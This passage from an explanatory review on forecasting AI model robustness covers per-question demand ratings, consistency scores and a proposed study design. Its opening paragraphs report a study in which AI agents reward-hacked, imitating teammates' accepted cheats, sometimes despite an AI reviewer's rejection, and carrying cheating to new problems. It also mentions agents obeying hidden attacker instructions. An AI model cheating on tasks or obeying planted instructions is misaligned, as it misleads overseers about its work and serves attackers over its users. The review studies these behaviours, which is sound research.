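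How often a model cheats also depends heavily on what it has just seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected it.

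The cheating carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, most people failed to apply a solution from one problem to the next without a hint, whereas these agents readily carried over an unwanted one. Skill at applying an earlier example to a new case, which analogy tests measure, may help a cheat spread.

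The same models can cheat rarely or almost always depending on their teammates' record, so a forecast of cheating has to specify the setting as well as the model. A puzzle score that predicted how agents behave alone could give badly wrong predictions for the same agents in a team.

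## Which measurements predict behaviour under shift better?

A model's puzzle score doesn't change with the task it faces, so the score can't predict success on one task and failure on another. Other measurements depend more on the task, and researchers have checked some of them against results not used to make the predictions.

Accuracy on the task itself has the best record. It predicted image models' accuracy on shifted pictures almost perfectly in three of Miller and colleagues' comparisons. Results on related tasks also help, as Kearns found with held-out tasks. In people, too, tests of job knowledge predict job performance better than tests of general cognitive ability, with estimated correlations of 0.40 and 0.31 in Sackett's 2022 review. But a company may have no test of the task it cares about, and average accuracy doesn't show which questions the model will get wrong.

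### Rating what each question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) forecast success on each question separately. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover skills such as logical reasoning and abstraction, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

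Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could meet the demand at each step up. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions by hand and settled their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

Zhou and colleagues then worked out each model's ability on each scale:

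1. Take one scale, such as logical reasoning, and keep only the questions that make no higher demand on any other scale.
2. Calculate the share the model gets right at each level of demand.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to those shares.
4. Find the level at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. That level is the model's ability.

The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

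where d is the question's demand, a is the model's ability and k is the steepness of the curve. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It got 62% of the questions behind that figure right. Repeating the hardest ones 500 times would push its average below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

Here is an invented question. A new tax rule lets people deduct 40% of the cost of a home office, up to 1,200 euros, and halves the deduction if the room is also a bedroom. How much can someone deduct if they spent 2,500 euros on an office they also sleep in? (The answer is 500 euros.) The table gives ratings for the question and abilities for two models, all invented.

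| Scale | Question's demand | Model A's ability | Model B's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | 1 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Applied knowledge, including law | 2 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Logical reasoning is the highest demand, so its curve gives a rough forecast. With k = 1.5, A's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^0.75), or 32%, and B's is 1 / (1 + e^−1.2), or 77%. A buyer who compared only the abstraction scores would have picked A, the model less likely to succeed by this forecast.

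### How accurate the forecasts were

Zhou and colleagues made their main forecasts with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, rather than with these curves. They trained it on each model's record of right and wrong answers, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess as inputs. They compared it with two forecasters that used the text of the question. One was a small Llama model tuned for the purpose, and the other was a random forest that used averaged word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words.

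The table shows how well each forecaster separated questions a model got right from those it got wrong, measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The figures are averages over 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| Forecast based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
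|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Tuned Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word vectors | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| One average score per model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The demand ratings had little advantage on familiar tasks but performed best on new ones. Their probabilities had an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the tuned Llama. A puzzle score would get 0.5 in every column because it gives the same forecast for every question. It could still help with the separate problem of choosing between models, but 15 models are too few to settle that.

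The tasks and benchmarks in the last two columns were new to the forecaster, but the models may have been trained on similar questions. The results therefore show that the ratings work on tasks and benchmarks new to the forecaster, but they are weaker evidence about how models behave on unfamiliar material. The scale for unusual questions is meant to help separate familiar from unfamiliar material, but it relies on GPT-4o's estimate of what is common on the internet.

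Forecasts were also worse for the strongest models. AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions.

This study also can't establish how much abstraction contributes to the forecasts, because benchmarks rarely require abstraction on its own. Across the 16,108 questions, the rated demand for abstraction correlated closely with the demands for logical reasoning and critical thinking, and its two strongest correlations were above 0.8.

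### Later work and criticism

*Nature* published a version of the study in 2026. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives the accuracy of the study's predictions on new tasks as about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is probably the AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models in the 2025 version. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 and 0.82.

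The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used ability profiles of 21 models to track progress over time, and criticised how the profiles are made. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of a question that demands level 4 in mathematics and similar subjects and level 3 in natural science. A model with an ability of 6 in the first and 1 in the second will probably fail because it doesn't know enough science. The profiling method counts this failure against the model's mathematics and leaves the question out when it estimates the model's science.

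One ability can also substitute for another. For example, a solver could calculate the distance between two villages from several documents, or already know it. A question at level 5 on every scale is also harder than one at level 5 only on logic, but both count the same towards a model's logic ability.

These criticisms affect the profiles more than the forecasts, because the random forest uses all the ratings at once and can learn some of these combinations. The lack of questions rated above 5 is a more serious problem for both. At least one model has now passed that level on every scale, so the questions can no longer show where the best models start to fail.

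Other researchers have extended the scales. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to tie the levels to real people's success rates, though the Policy Lab considers its estimates for the world population too fragile to use. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring propensities, or what a model tends to do, as well as capabilities. Something like this is needed for adversarial shifts, because an agent that obeys a hidden instruction is usually able to ignore it.

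### Scoring consistency

An average can also hide how a model's mistakes are spread across questions. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions four times and make 12 mistakes. One gets the same three questions wrong every time, while the other makes its 12 mistakes on 12 different questions. Both score 97%, but the first is always right on 97 questions and the second on only 88. The first model's failures are also easier to work around, because its users can find the three questions it gets wrong and handle them another way.

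Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this on 18 models with 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with one original and three variants that have different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

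The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. They could solve every family when given four tries, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a missing skill.

The consistency score also separated models that otherwise looked the same. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the share of families a model could solve within four tries ranged from 98.5% to 100%, while the share it solved consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

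These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a low score may be weak evidence about how a model handles text-only tasks. The exam also can't show whether analogy skill correlates with consistency, because it has no questions on analogical reasoning, though that is one of the 23 skills it lists.

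Because the variants are surface shifts, the exam measures one kind of robustness directly rather than predicting it. It is much less certain whether a model that is consistent on mugs and neon signs will also be consistent on refund requests. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review largely of personality and values tests, found that models' consistency depended on what the test measured, its format and the prompt, which is evidence against consistency being a fixed trait of a model. A direct check would rank many models with the same average accuracy by their consistency on two unrelated tests and see whether the rankings agree.

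*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that reliability depends on who uses a model and how. A benchmark result counts as evidence only if its questions resemble the intended use or a good argument connects the two. On this view, a company that wants to forecast how a model will handle customers' emails should take a random sample of real ones, misspellings included, and run the model on each one several times. The sample would be good evidence about ordinary use but a poor way to find rare faults. It would also go out of date when customers started asking for something new, which is when abstraction tests are supposed to help.

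### Signals inside the model

Measuring a model's internal activity could in principle reveal a shortcut before it causes a mistake. Li and Webb's flip rate, for example, fell sharply in small networks whose scores hardly changed. Symbolic heads are too common among large models for their presence alone to be a useful predictor.

Researchers have had some success at predicting whether individual answers will be correct. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the estimates became less accurate. In 2024, Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect errors from a model's internal activity, but the classifiers did not carry over well from one dataset to another.

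In 2025, Jing Huang and colleagues first found the internal variables that cause a model's answer, then used the values of those variables to predict whether the answer would be right. Under distribution shift, this worked better than using internal activity without checking what it does. This is the most promising of the three approaches, but it requires researchers to know how the model does each task, and nobody knows that for long tasks such as fixing a bug.

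All three studies predict which answers a given model will get right. To predict which of many models will be more robust, researchers would need a measure that means the same thing in every model. Such a measure is difficult to find when the models differ in size and design.

### A study that could answer the question

A decisive study would test whether abstraction scores improve forecasts for models of equal capability. It might go as follows:

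1. **Choose the models.** Include as many developers as possible and only a few models from each family. Fix the reasoning effort and the surrounding software in advance.
2. **Measure abstraction.** Use new, hidden puzzles in several formats. Score answers that come from the intended rule separately from those that come from shortcuts, and add test grids on which the common shortcuts fail.
3. **Measure capability.** Use benchmarks that contain neither the puzzles nor the outcomes.
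4. **Publish the predictions.** State which score should predict which outcome, how strongly, and what result would count as failure.
5. **Measure the outcomes.** Give the models ordinary office tasks, then the same tasks with misspellings and dialect (surface shift), with tools and rules invented after the models' release (task shift), and with hidden instructions from attackers who can adapt (adversarial shift).
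6. **Compare the forecasts.** Predict the results of developers left out of the fitting, first from capability alone and then with each abstraction score added. Do the same with demand ratings and consistency scores.

Publishing predictions first matters because the study would produce dozens of correlations, and a few would look impressive by chance. Separating correct answers that use the intended rule from those that use shortcuts would test whether the intended rule matters. If abstraction makes models robust, the answers that use the intended rule should predict the outcomes better.

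The number of models depends on the size of the effect. For a partial correlation r with one variable held constant, a standard approximation is

n = 4 + ((z₁ + z₂) / atanh r)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% threshold, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The function atanh puts correlations on a scale where their margins of error are about equal, and atanh 0.3 is about 0.31. The formula then gives 4 + 82 = 86 independent models. The table shows the number for other requirements.

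| Requirement, for a partial correlation of 0.3 | Models |
|---|---|
| 50% chance of detecting it | 45 |
| 80% chance | 86 |
| 80% chance for each of three outcomes, with a threshold of 5% ÷ 3 | 114 |
| The same, with the models in families of four | about 195 |

The last row assumes that members of a family correlate at 0.5 on both abstraction and the outcome after accounting for capability. This multiplies the required sample size by roughly 1 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75. The study would then need nearly 50 unrelated families, which may be more than exist among capable models.

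Adding models would not fix an imprecise capability score, which produced a false partial correlation of about 0.25 in the earlier invented example. To bring that below 0.1, the score would have to correlate with true capability at about 0.97 instead of 0.9. The researchers could estimate the score's error by calculating it twice, from separate sets of benchmarks, and comparing the two results.

Even a real partial correlation of 0.3 would improve forecasts only slightly. It would account for 9% of the variation that capability leaves unexplained, or about 5% of the total variation if capability correlates with robustness at 0.65.

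Training new models for this comparison would avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers could train many small models on the same data, give a randomly chosen half extra practice at finding rules, and compare the two groups under all three kinds of shift. About 40 models in each group would be enough to detect an effect of similar size. Random assignment would make the groups otherwise equal on average, so researchers would not need a capability score to separate the effect of the practice from earlier differences. However, the practice might raise general capability along with abstraction, and small models may not respond to it as large ones do.
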